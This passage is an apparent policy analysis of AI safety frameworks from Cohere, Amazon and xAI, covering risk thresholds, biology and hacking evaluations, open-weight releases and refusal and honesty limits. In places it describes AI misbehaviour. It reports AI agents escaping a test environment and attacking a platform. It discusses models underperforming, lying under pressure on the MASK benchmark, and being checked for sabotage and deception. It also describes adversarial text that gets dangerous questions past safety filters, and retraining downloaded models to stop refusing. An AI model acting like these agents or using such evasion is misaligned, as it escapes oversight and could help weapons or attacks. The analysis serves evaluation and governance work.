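Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, argues that a model's risks depend heavily on who uses it and where, so a supplier to businesses should worry about different things from a company with a public chatbot. Magic's lighter duties were supposed to end when its models reached a certain score, but Cohere's framework gives no such score.

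SaferAI gave this framework its lowest score, but Cohere did not invent its argument to meet the Paris deadline. Eight months before the Seoul summit, chief executive Aidan Gomez was already arguing in an Axios interview, *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023), that enterprise AI companies need different rules from consumer-facing ones.

### Harms that businesses are likely to meet

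In its framework, Cohere says businesses consider a model safe to use when it doesn't produce harmful outputs and nobody can breach the systems and data around it. The company therefore estimates how likely and severe each harm would be inside a business.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
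| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Writing code that could spread malware in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

The first two are accidents and the last two are deliberate misuse. Cohere rates both kinds of misuse as unlikely because enterprises typically control what their staff may do with company systems. An employee who asked the office AI assistant for malware would probably leave a record and risk losing their job.

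Much of this is sensible. A biased CV summary can keep someone from getting a job, yet METR lists only two of the twelve frameworks, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, as covering discrimination. Cohere also treats excessive refusals as a possible harm, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones. To protect data, it offers installations that it can't see into, and it has outsiders try to break into its software before significant releases.

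However, Cohere calls the ratings illustrative and gives no rule for combining likelihood with severity. The lack of a rule matters most for rare disasters. Suppose biased summaries cause 200 people to lose a job each year, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an employee uses the model to write malware that harms five million people. The malware would harm 500 people a year on average, so it would be the bigger problem. A chance of one in a million could reasonably be called "low" too, but the malware would then harm only five people a year on average, fewer than the biased summaries would.

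### Catastrophic risk and the rule for release

Cohere discusses catastrophic risk in the second half of the framework, mainly to explain why it doesn't organise its work around such risk. It describes how other companies set thresholds for abilities such as self-replication or help with biological weapons, then objects that research on these dangers often lacks clear threat models and developed methods. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but not at the other steps towards a weapon, and don't systematically compare language models with the internet.

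Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Cohere (2025) was blunter when it announced the framework on 11 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit opened. It linked the framework to its Seoul pledge but said the framework was "not focused on speculative risks".

Cohere had a point about the research, but weak evidence leaves the size of a risk uncertain and doesn't show that the risk is small. Some better evidence was also appearing. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices with biological tasks. OpenAI said versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Cohere could reasonably have doubted OpenAI's judgement, but it would have needed its own tests to know whether its models had the same problem.

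Under its framework, Cohere considers a model ready for release when its tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a rule it calls its "bright line". The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the company's chief scientist.

This rule is the closest the framework comes to the thresholds that signatories promised in Seoul. It is firmer than a promise to consider the risks, because it means Cohere shouldn't release a model that discriminates noticeably more than its predecessor. But the rule covers regressions, and a new ability isn't a regression. Suppose an old model and a new one each agree to 50 out of 1,000 requests for malware, but the old model's code works once and the new model's works 30 times. The new model could pass a test of refusals even though it produces 30 times as much working malware.

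### Judging use and capability together

Cohere argues that safety duties should be proportionate to how a model is used, whereas METR's template and Magic tie them to what a model can do. Cohere's approach doesn't always mean lighter duties. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Cohere (2025) asked the government to direct the most scrutiny towards uses that affect security or people's rights. Banks and defence ministries, both among Cohere's customers, could easily face more scrutiny under that approach than a company with a harmless consumer app.

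But a model's capability affects how much harm a given use can do. A dishonest employee might get only a clumsy phishing email out of a weak model, but a working attack on a rival's network out of a much stronger one. If the employer upgrades the model without changing its controls, a single failure of those controls can do more harm.

Cohere doesn't name a capability level at which its approach would change. In principle, the framework should cover a danger once it can be measured, but Cohere decides when the evidence is good enough, so outsiders can't tell when the company ought to act.

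NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, takes more account of capability. METR says NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without human supervision. The framework covers hacking, persuasion, large-scale unlawful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Suppose a company using such an approach scores each of the three factors from 1 to 5 and requires extra safeguards when the total reaches 8. (These numbers are invented, not NVIDIA's.) A model that summarises contracts scores 2 for capability, 2 for use and 1 for autonomy, for a total of 5. The company then installs a stronger model, which raises the capability score to 4 and the total to 7. Later it lets the model edit contracts and send them to clients without approval, which raises autonomy to 3 and the total to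 9. The extra safeguards now apply, although the customer and its business have not changed.

Adding up scores can let a harmless use offset a dangerous capability. A model that scores the maximum 5 for capability but 1 for each of the other factors would total 7 and need no extra safeguards. The company could fix this by requiring extra safeguards whenever a model scores 5 for capability.

NVIDIA's framework appears to have no such rule, since METR's tally lists no capability thresholds for it. METR does credit NVIDIA with conditions for halting development, which Cohere lacks. NVIDIA's approach is therefore a better starting point than Cohere's, but it still leaves outsiders unsure when the company would have to do more.

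### What happens when anyone can download the model

Cohere's low rating for malware depends on an employer supervising the user, but many people can use its models without that supervision. In May 2026 the company released Command A+. Cohere's *Model Card for Command A+* (2026) describes the model as optimised for reasoning and for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions.

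The terms depend on how someone gets the model. According to Cohere's *Command A+* (2026), commercial customers sign agreements that include the company's Usage Policy. Anyone else can download the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use and modification for any purpose. If someone uses a downloaded copy to write malware, they are still breaking the law, but they have no contract with Cohere.

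VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports that Cohere had not released a model under this licence before. But in March 2025, a month after publishing the framework, Cohere had let anyone download the weights of the original Command A for research if they accepted a licence and shared their contact details (Cohere, 2025). Asking for contact details might discourage a careless student, but a criminal can easily give a false name.

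A small group of criminals could also afford to run Command A+, and Cohere couldn't cut them off. Cohere says the model can run on two NVIDIA H100 chips. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the hardware would cost $4 an hour.

According to Cohere's framework, the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. By that reasoning, an open release needs its own assessment, with a malware rating that doesn't rely on an employer's controls. The premise about enterprise controls may still be true of Cohere's business customers, but it doesn't cover everyone who can use Command A+.

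Command A+ was also much better at some tasks than the model before it. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* reports that it scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding test, up from 3% for Command A Reasoning. On a test of agents in telecoms customer service, the score rose from 37% to 85%. Neither test measures hacking, and 25% is still a low score. But an eightfold rise in a coding score is a good reason to test a model's hacking ability before releasing its weights, and the no-regressions rule treats that rise only as an improvement.

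The tests that Cohere promises in its framework are mostly useful to businesses, such as banks. They include BOLD, a bias benchmark whose results Cohere publishes, and attempts by outside specialists to break into the software that contains its models. Neither would show what a stranger could do with a downloaded model after retraining it to stop refusing requests. To find that out, Cohere would have to remove the refusals itself and then test the model on hacking and biology, which it does not promise to do in the framework.

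Enterprise controls are a weaker defence of Command A+ than an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. Attackers could already download strong Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, released a month earlier, so another open-weight model may have added little danger. To support this argument, Cohere would have to compare capabilities, which its framework doesn't require.

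Cohere also supports openness on principle. In BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*, co-founder Nick Frosst argues that AI will empower people only if they own it, and that this requires companies to open-source their models. Cohere also wanted to give businesses an alternative to the popular open models from China.

### Private installations

Cohere also gives up some control when it sells to businesses and governments. Nolan (2026) explains in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that customers can run its models in their own data centres, where Cohere has no remote access and cannot revoke the service.

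Customers value this because it protects them from losing access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from all users until the government lifted the order. According to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026), many companies and governments then contacted Cohere.

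The same feature makes misuse harder to stop. In its framework, Cohere says it watches for abuse where it can see how people use its models, and works with customers with private deployments so that they understand their own responsibility for monitoring. A bank probably has good controls because its regulators require them. A small company with two IT staff may not, and Cohere can't inspect the installation to check.

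### What Cohere told the Senate and the White House

Cohere's framework doesn't claim that its models are also too weak to cause a catastrophe. The company's supporters might argue this, but its statements to American officials make the argument awkward. In its written evidence to the Senate, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere called itself "a frontier foundational model developer" whose models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In its 2025 White House submission, it said developers' models were converging on general uses and benchmarks, with the most advanced versions performing "about the same".

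If Cohere's models perform about as well as those of the leading developers, they may pose some of the same dangers those developers have found in their own models. Cohere would also find it hard to argue that the Seoul commitments don't cover its models.

Both statements probably made Cohere look stronger than it was. SaferAI did not place it among the five companies with the most capable models, though a company can compete for customers without matching its rivals on every test. Cohere also had a reason to sound strong, since it wanted the government to buy AI from newer companies and give smaller developers more say in policy. It made its claim about convergence while arguing that general benchmarks are a poor measure of whether a model is useful on an assembly line or in a local bank.

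Cohere described its business differently in Canada. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* presents a company that has bet on smaller, custom models for businesses rather than pursuing larger frontier models. That strategy fits a light framework much better, but a regulator would need test results to know which account was closer to the truth.

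Cohere has been more consistent on catastrophic risk. It told the Senate that stoking existential fear was a distraction, and perhaps a convenient one for established companies. In 2025 it asked the White House to put AI adoption ahead of "highly speculative hazards". Cohere seems to have believed its argument before the Seoul pledge gave it a reason to write a framework. That counts against the simplest version of the minimal-compliance charge, but it doesn't show that the framework is adequate.

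### Objections to rules shaped by the largest laboratories

By September 2026, Cohere was arguing mainly about who should write the rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to develop its most capable models more slowly so that safety research could catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that his first step was to place independent evaluators inside the leading companies.

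Gomez responded the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and says he doesn't downplay the risks. He objects that a handful of dominant companies would set safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology progresses, while asking for looser competition rules. He calls this a cartel and wants standards based on scientific evidence instead.

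Gomez's main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as official rating organisations, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. The firms earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they graded. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez fears that a few approved AI evaluators could become just as entrenched.

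Gomez doesn't want companies to regulate themselves either. He told a Toronto conference that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also called for global coordination.

The competition worry is serious. Holland & Knight warn that American antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output. But Cohere has a commercial interest in raising this worry, since it sells itself as an alternative to dependence on Silicon Valley.

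If evaluators fail because they depend on the companies they grade, the ratings example supports making them more independent, which is not what Cohere concluded in its framework. Cohere's own chief scientist decides whether its models are safe to release, and an employee is less independent than a paid rating agency.

The largest companies also disagree about what the rules should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's proposals, which include random assignment of outside assessors and a government agency that could block dangerous releases. Both would partly address Gomez's concerns. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, which is closer to what he fears. Meta rejects any review before release.

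Gomez's demand for evidence has also become easier to meet. In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The models involved were much stronger than Cohere's, so the incident doesn't show that Command A+ could do the same, but autonomous AI attacks are now an observed danger. Gomez also warns in his essay that hacking is getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. By Cohere's standard of "known, measurable, or observable" risks, its framework should now cover both autonomous attacks and cheaper hacking, including for people who download its models at home.

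## Amazon's tests of whether its Nova models reach its thresholds

Amazon has published results of tests of whether two of its Nova models could contribute to a catastrophe, whereas Cohere's framework includes no such test. SaferAI left Amazon off its list of the five most capable developers, so Amazon is a useful example of a developer behind the leaders that offers evidence for the claim that its models can't contribute to a catastrophe.

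Amazon made a similar claim before it had a framework. In its *AI Safety Summit* statement, written for the 2023 Bletchley summit, the company said its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with access to the internet alone.

### Three critical thresholds

In its February 2025 framework, Amazon set one threshold in each of three areas.

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
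|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Instruct a non-expert well enough that they could reliably make and use such a weapon |
| Hacking | Enable someone with roughly undergraduate training to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

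For weapons and hacking, only help beyond what public research and existing tools already provide counts.

Amazon promises to test each frontier model before release with a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the limit of what the model can do. A separate evaluation then checks the safeguards. If a model meets a threshold, Amazon won't release it until the safeguards are adequate. Amazon repeats the promise of maximal testing in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

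### What Amazon found in Nova Premier

Amazon released Nova Premier, its most capable model in mid-2025, on 30 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), who all worked for Amazon, published the detailed test results in July in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*.

The biology benchmarks showed a clear improvement over the previous model, Nova Pro. On ProtocolQA, where a model must correct an error in a laboratory procedure, the score rose from 34% to 48%. On BioLP-Bench, a harder, open-ended test of the same kind, it rose from 10% to 23%. That is slightly above the 20% that METR's template gives for GPT-4o, so a developer using the template as METR advises would have had to begin a full evaluation.

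Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, then asked Nova Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three specialists scored each answer "blind", meaning without knowing each other's marks and possibly without knowing which model had written it. Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The specialists had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it should definitely not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

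Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, but called the analysis limited and exploratory. An uplift study, which compares people working with the model against people working without it, would have given more direct evidence. Amazon lists uplift studies among its methods, but Krishna and colleagues report none for this model.

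Nova Premier showed more knowledge of hacking than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. The model got one attempt at each. In one challenge, it had planned an attack when Amazon's content filters cut it off. It also left several cryptography puzzles unfinished, which Krishna and colleagues attributed to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If they are right, the score partly measures the model's reluctance rather than its ability.

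Amazon's own security teams did the expert red teaming, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. They asked it to help write malware that would evade detection, and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They concluded that the model met the safety requirements, citing its refusals and filters, but they gave no success rates.

For AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a deliberately damaged model. It worked out the model's structure from error messages, then submitted a repair that failed to run. METR rescored the work on six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solutions. It saw no sign that refusals had made Nova Premier look less capable than it was.

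Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model had to cooperate or compete on a research goal. Judge models flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. After review, Amazon decided that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. METR read the logs, saw no sabotage or deception, and recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off.

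Krishna and colleagues conclude that Nova Premier is safe for public release and state that external reviewers agree. But the reviewers' reported findings are narrower. METR assessed only AI research, Nemesys tested only biology, and no outsider assessed hacking.

### Nova 2.0 Lite and the models after it

Amazon announced its next generation of Nova models in December 2025. The following month, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reported on one of the smaller models.

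| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (multiple choice) | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry (multiple choice) | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 10–11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix problems in difficult virology experiments. Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored higher than expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% with internet access. The July report on Nova Premier didn't include this test, and readers learned Nova Premier's score only in January, about eight months after the model's release.

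This time Nemesys did carry out an uplift study, with nearly 800 participants. It judged Nova 2.0 Lite below the overall CBRN threshold but found that the model gave participants meaningful help with radiological weapons by improving the scientific and technical parts of their attack plans. Amazon responded with more filtering and monitoring. A company that wanted only reassuring results would probably not have paid for a study this large or published that finding. However, Krishna and colleagues give no scores or group sizes and don't describe the tasks, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

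The hacking tests were more realistic too. Testers connected the model to practice networks from Hack The Box, a training company, and had it work alone, then with hints, then alongside a person. They report a marginal improvement in cloud security testing, "within 10% of human baseline", but don't explain who the humans were or how well they did. METR again judged, mainly from transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, that the model didn't cross the AI research threshold.

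Amazon described Nova 2 Pro as the strongest of its new models and said it equalled or beat GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 benchmarks. Amazon promised to report on other Nova models as they became generally available, and systems-analysis.ru lists Pro as still in preview in mid-2026. Amazon may therefore have kept its promise while customers used a stronger model than Nova 2.0 Lite, the one in the January report.

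By July 2026 Amazon had begun to retire Premier and most of its other flagship Nova models, according to *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, a Business Insider report carried by The Spokesman-Review. Amazon's next major release, in December, was Ergo, which Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes as the company's first in-house open-weight model.

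### What an outsider needs to check the claim

Outsiders can check a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability only if the developer supplies several kinds of evidence. The table rates Amazon's two reports on seven of them.

| Requirement | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable threshold | No | No |
| Tests easier than the dangerous task | Yes, but it did well on some | Yes, but it did well on some |
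| Strong elicitation | No | Partly, for AI research |
| Human baselines | No | Partly |
| A stated safety margin | No | No |
| Access for independent testers | Partly | Partly |
| An expiry date | No | No |

Amazon's thresholds use terms like "reliably" and "material uplift" without giving a figure, such as a doubling of novices' success rate on a laboratory task. Leading companies have also struggled to set specific thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose one, and shared its list of worrying CBRN capabilities only with selected organisations.

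Tests should be easier than the dangerous task, so that failing them is evidence that a model can't do the task. Someone who can't correct a written laboratory procedure is unlikely to make a pathogen, so a model that fails such a test probably can't guide a novice through the work. A model that passes may still be harmless, but the developer then needs a harder test to show it. By this standard, Amazon's claim that Nova Premier is below its AI research threshold is convincing, since the model struggled with engineering tasks far simpler than replacing a research team. Amazon's claim about biology is weaker, because the model did well on several of the easier tests and Amazon had no uplift study to support the claim.

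Amazon has only one threshold per area, so Nemesys's finding of a "necessary but not sufficient" capability didn't oblige the company to do anything. A second, lower threshold would have helped. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes frameworks as typically using two kinds of threshold in sequence, starting with one for enabling capabilities.

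To elicit a model's capabilities strongly, testers should switch off the filters and, ideally, train the model to stop refusing. Amazon left filters on in some of Nova Premier's tests, which fits poorly with its promise to measure maximal capability. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon gave METR information that helped rule out severe under-elicitation in the AI research tests. Amazon reported no similar assurance for the biology tests, whose good results Krishna and colleagues credit partly to existing safety systems.

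Human baselines are scores from people on the same test. Without them, readers can't tell whether 48% on ProtocolQA is excellent or poor. The virology test has an expert baseline, and the uplift study presumably had a comparison group, but Amazon didn't publish that group's results.

Independent testers need to be able to run their own experiments. METR mostly read what Amazon gave it, which is useful but lets the developer choose the experiments. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a fuller arrangement for OpenAI's GPT-5, in which METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and OpenAI answered an assurance checklist. METR had also given Amazon feedback on its framework, though according to METR's *Featured Research* page it takes no payment for risk assessments.

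An independent reviewer must also be free to disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. After seeing non-public material, METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

A claim that a model falls below a threshold needs an expiry date, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. METR advised Amazon to retest Nova Premier periodically, and Amazon's framework requires new tests before major updates, but neither report states when its conclusion expires. Amazon also sells a service, Nova Forge, that lets customers add their own data early in a model's training. A company that added a large collection of virology data could produce a model whose abilities Amazon had never measured.

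### How better elicitation uses up a margin

Suppose a model scores 40% on a biology test where experts average 60%. The developer reports the 20-point gap and claims that the model is well below expert level. An outside tester then gives the same model a search tool, better prompts and more time, and its score rises to 55%, which narrows the gap to 5 points.

A gap of 5 points may be too small to detect. If the test has 100 questions, chance alone could move a score of 55% by about 10 points either way, so the model's true score could be between 45% and 65%, a range that includes the experts' average. The developer could honestly claim only that its model did slightly worse than experts in this test.

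The developer could have prevented an argument about this by setting a margin in advance. Suppose it had promised that any score within 10 points of the experts' would not count as showing that the model lacks the capability. The limit would then be 50%. The improved score of 55% exceeds that limit, although the original 40% did not, so the developer would have to run an uplift study or apply safeguards.

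The gap also affects how long the claim can hold. If better tools and prompts add 2 points a month, a 20-point gap closes in ten months and a 5-point gap in two and a half. A retest after six months would be reasonable for the larger gap but too late for the smaller one.

Nova Premier scored about 8 points above the experts on the virology test, so Amazon couldn't use the test to show that the model was too weak to help a novice make a virus. The score doesn't prove that it could help, since answering questions is easier than doing the experiment. Amazon therefore needed direct evidence about what novices could do with the model.

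### High thresholds and chosen tests

If a company sets a threshold high enough, its claim that a model can't reach it is almost automatically true. Amazon's AI research threshold requires a model to replace human researchers and automate the whole process. A model that did 90% of the work would greatly speed up development but still fall below the threshold.

The weapons threshold has a similar problem because of the word "reliably". Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a weapon, and ten would succeed without a model but 100 would succeed with one. Most would still fail, so Amazon could argue that the model hadn't reached its threshold. OpenAI's equivalent threshold, meaningful assistance to novices, would probably cover that model.

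A high threshold for withholding a product is defensible, because a company shouldn't have to take such a drastic step every time a model gives someone slightly better advice. The same reasoning supports adding a second, lower threshold that triggers more testing. A company should also keep its wording fixed. In January, Krishna and colleagues at one point described the hacking threshold as enabling a non-expert, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A model has to do more to turn a non-expert into a capable attacker, so the reworded threshold is easier to stay below.

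The developer also chooses the tests, and can change them between reports. Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests in the introduction to the January report but give no results from them. Nova Premier's agents had drawn nearly twice as many flags as Nova Pro's in those tests, and new results would have shown whether the rise continued. Amazon may have had an innocent reason for dropping the tests. It could have removed the doubt by publishing its list of tests before training the model, or by letting METR choose one of them.

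### Cheaper evidence for small companies

Full testing can be expensive. At a hypothetical $300 per participant, an 800-person study like the one Nemesys ran would cost $240,000, not counting pay for the specialists who design and mark the tasks. Amazon can easily afford that, but a startup might not be able to.

The multiple-choice tests are much cheaper. The WMDP biology and chemistry sets contain 1,681 questions. If each question used 300 tokens and each answer 2,000, running them all at Amazon's price for Ergo would cost about $11. A small company whose model did badly on a range of cheap tests, despite good elicitation, could reasonably skip the more expensive ones.

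A small company could save more by comparing its model with a stronger one that others have tested. Suppose independent testers removed a leading model's safeguards and found that it couldn't help novices make a pathogen. If the small company's model scores 20 points lower on every relevant biology benchmark, it very probably can't either, and the company has only had to run the benchmarks.

Nova Premier had no published uplift study, but its biology and chemistry scores were close to those of Nova 2.0 Lite, which had one. This similarity makes it more likely that Premier was below the threshold for biological weapons. It also suggests that Premier could have given help similar to Nova 2.0 Lite's with radiological weapons for months before Amazon added safeguards in response to Lite's study.

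A follower can't establish that its model is safe by showing that it is weaker than a model that might itself be dangerous, such as those that leading companies released with extra safeguards in 2025. It needs to compare its model with one that testers found to be harmless without safeguards, which may be several years old.

Overall scores can also hide a particular strength. International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's internal software test, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Ergo scored higher than both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, another software engineering test, according to Amazon's own figures in PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026*. Because a model can trail on one programming test and lead on another, a comparison has to use tests close to the danger in question.

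Open weights make the comparison even less reliable, because users can retrain the model. Amazon's licence for Ergo allows this, and people who run their own copies can leave out Amazon's filters. The Nova results depended partly on refusals and filters, so they are weak evidence about Ergo. As with Cohere's Command A+, Amazon would need to test a copy of Ergo trained to stop refusing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argued in December 2025 that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous but that DeepSeek should still have tested it before release.

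## xAI's framework as its models reached the frontier

Proportionate duties should grow as a company's models become more capable. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a good test because it wrote its first framework before releasing its strongest Grok models and has replaced that framework three times since.

| Version | Models covered | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | Future models not yet in development | Examples only |
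| 20 August 2025 | xAI's models | Two, on refusals and honesty |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI's models | The same two |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI's frontier models | None |

### A draft that probably never applied to a release

xAI (2025) published the draft on the first day of the Paris summit and expected it to apply only to future models "not currently in development". That excluded Grok 3, which came out later the same month, and apparently Grok 4 too. In a disclosure attached to its December framework, xAI (2025) says it began training both models in about September 2024. The first model on that list to start training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in May 2025. By the time xAI released it in November, the August version had replaced the draft.

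xAI could have argued that Grok 4 was still a future model in February, since a lot of the work on it may have come later. But then the draft would have applied, and xAI had said in it that it intended to run a list of dangerous-capability tests before any public release. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July, the company released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, although it claimed to have evaluated the model internally.

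xAI had also promised an updated framework within three months, which made the deadline 10 May. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported four days later that nothing had appeared. xAI had reissued the draft on 20 February with the same promise, in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), but counting from then moves the deadline only to 20 May. The new version is dated 20 August, so it was at least three months late, and Grok 4 came out in between.

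### The capability limits that xAI dropped

In the draft, xAI listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, each with an example limit, and said it would choose the real limits later. The table shows five of these tests, with the scores that xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports for later Grok models without safeguards.

| Test | Example limit | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
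|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 55% | 54% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% | 91% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 76% | 79% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024, ten attempts) | 43% | 53% |
| WMDP, hacking | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% | 91% |

xAI's example limits make more sense as limits on what a model will reveal with its safeguards on than as limits on what a competitive model knows, because GPT-4 already scored above two of them. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the stated limits, although it allowed for releases whose benefits outweighed the risk on a particular test.

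A limit of this kind requires more of xAI as its models get stronger, even if xAI doesn't rewrite the framework. If blocked questions count as wrong and a filter is equally likely to block questions the model can and can't answer, it would have to block at least 73% of the virology questions to bring Grok 4's score down from 55% to 15%. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, scored 67.4% without safeguards, so its filter would have to block at least 78%.

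xAI never adopted these numbers. In the August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) kept four of the benchmark families, covering virology, hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, but attached no limit to any of them. It said only that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on how a model performs.

### What a refusal limit can show

The August version sets one limit on misuse. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The restricted subjects include getting around controls on biological supplies and growing dangerous viruses in animal cells.

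This is a useful test of safeguards. If xAI runs it on the finished product, a pass means someone who asks an obviously dangerous question usually won't get an answer. The test doesn't measure how good the answers would be, so a model that knows almost no biology could fail by answering everything badly, and an expert-level model could pass by refusing.

The limit also stays at 1 in 20 however capable the model becomes. If a new model's answers are twice as useful to an attacker, xAI would have to halve the share that gets through to keep the risk roughly the same. An attacker can also reword a question and try again. If each rewording had an independent 4% chance of success, a model would pass the test, but someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

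The result depends on how hard the testers try to trick the filter. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the filter that screens questions before they reach the model. It missed 3% of restricted biology questions, which is within the limit of 1 in 20. When the testers added text designed to trick it, it missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. The model can still refuse questions that the filter misses, but it would have to refuse more than three-quarters of the biology questions missed under attack to keep the share it answers below 1 in 20. xAI doesn't specify in its framework whether questions with such added text count towards the limit.

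The refusal rate depends even more on which questions the testers ask. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of xAI's own set of dangerous biology questions. When an outside tester, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) names as LatchBio, had it attempt biology tasks as an agent, xAI reports that it refused 59.2% of the adversarial ones. It was still the only model tested that refused more than half of the adversarial tasks and completed more than half of the routine ones. A model that attempts a dangerous task may not succeed, and a harmful purpose is probably harder to spot in a long task than in a direct question. Even so, anyone who saw only the 100% score would trust the safeguards far too much.

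Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because the model had refused every task. Six days later xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, Anthropic's own result for the model with its safeguards off.

### What an honesty limit can show

The other limit in the August version concerns loss of control, when people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. A model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

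MASK testers first put the model in a situation that rewards lying, such as acting for a company with a faulty product. They then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

Suppose a model has consistent beliefs about 80 out of 100 questions. If it contradicts 43 of those beliefs under pressure, its dishonesty rate is 43%, although it lied on more than half of the questions where it had a consistent belief. A model that gave inconsistent answers to more of the neutral questions would look more honest.

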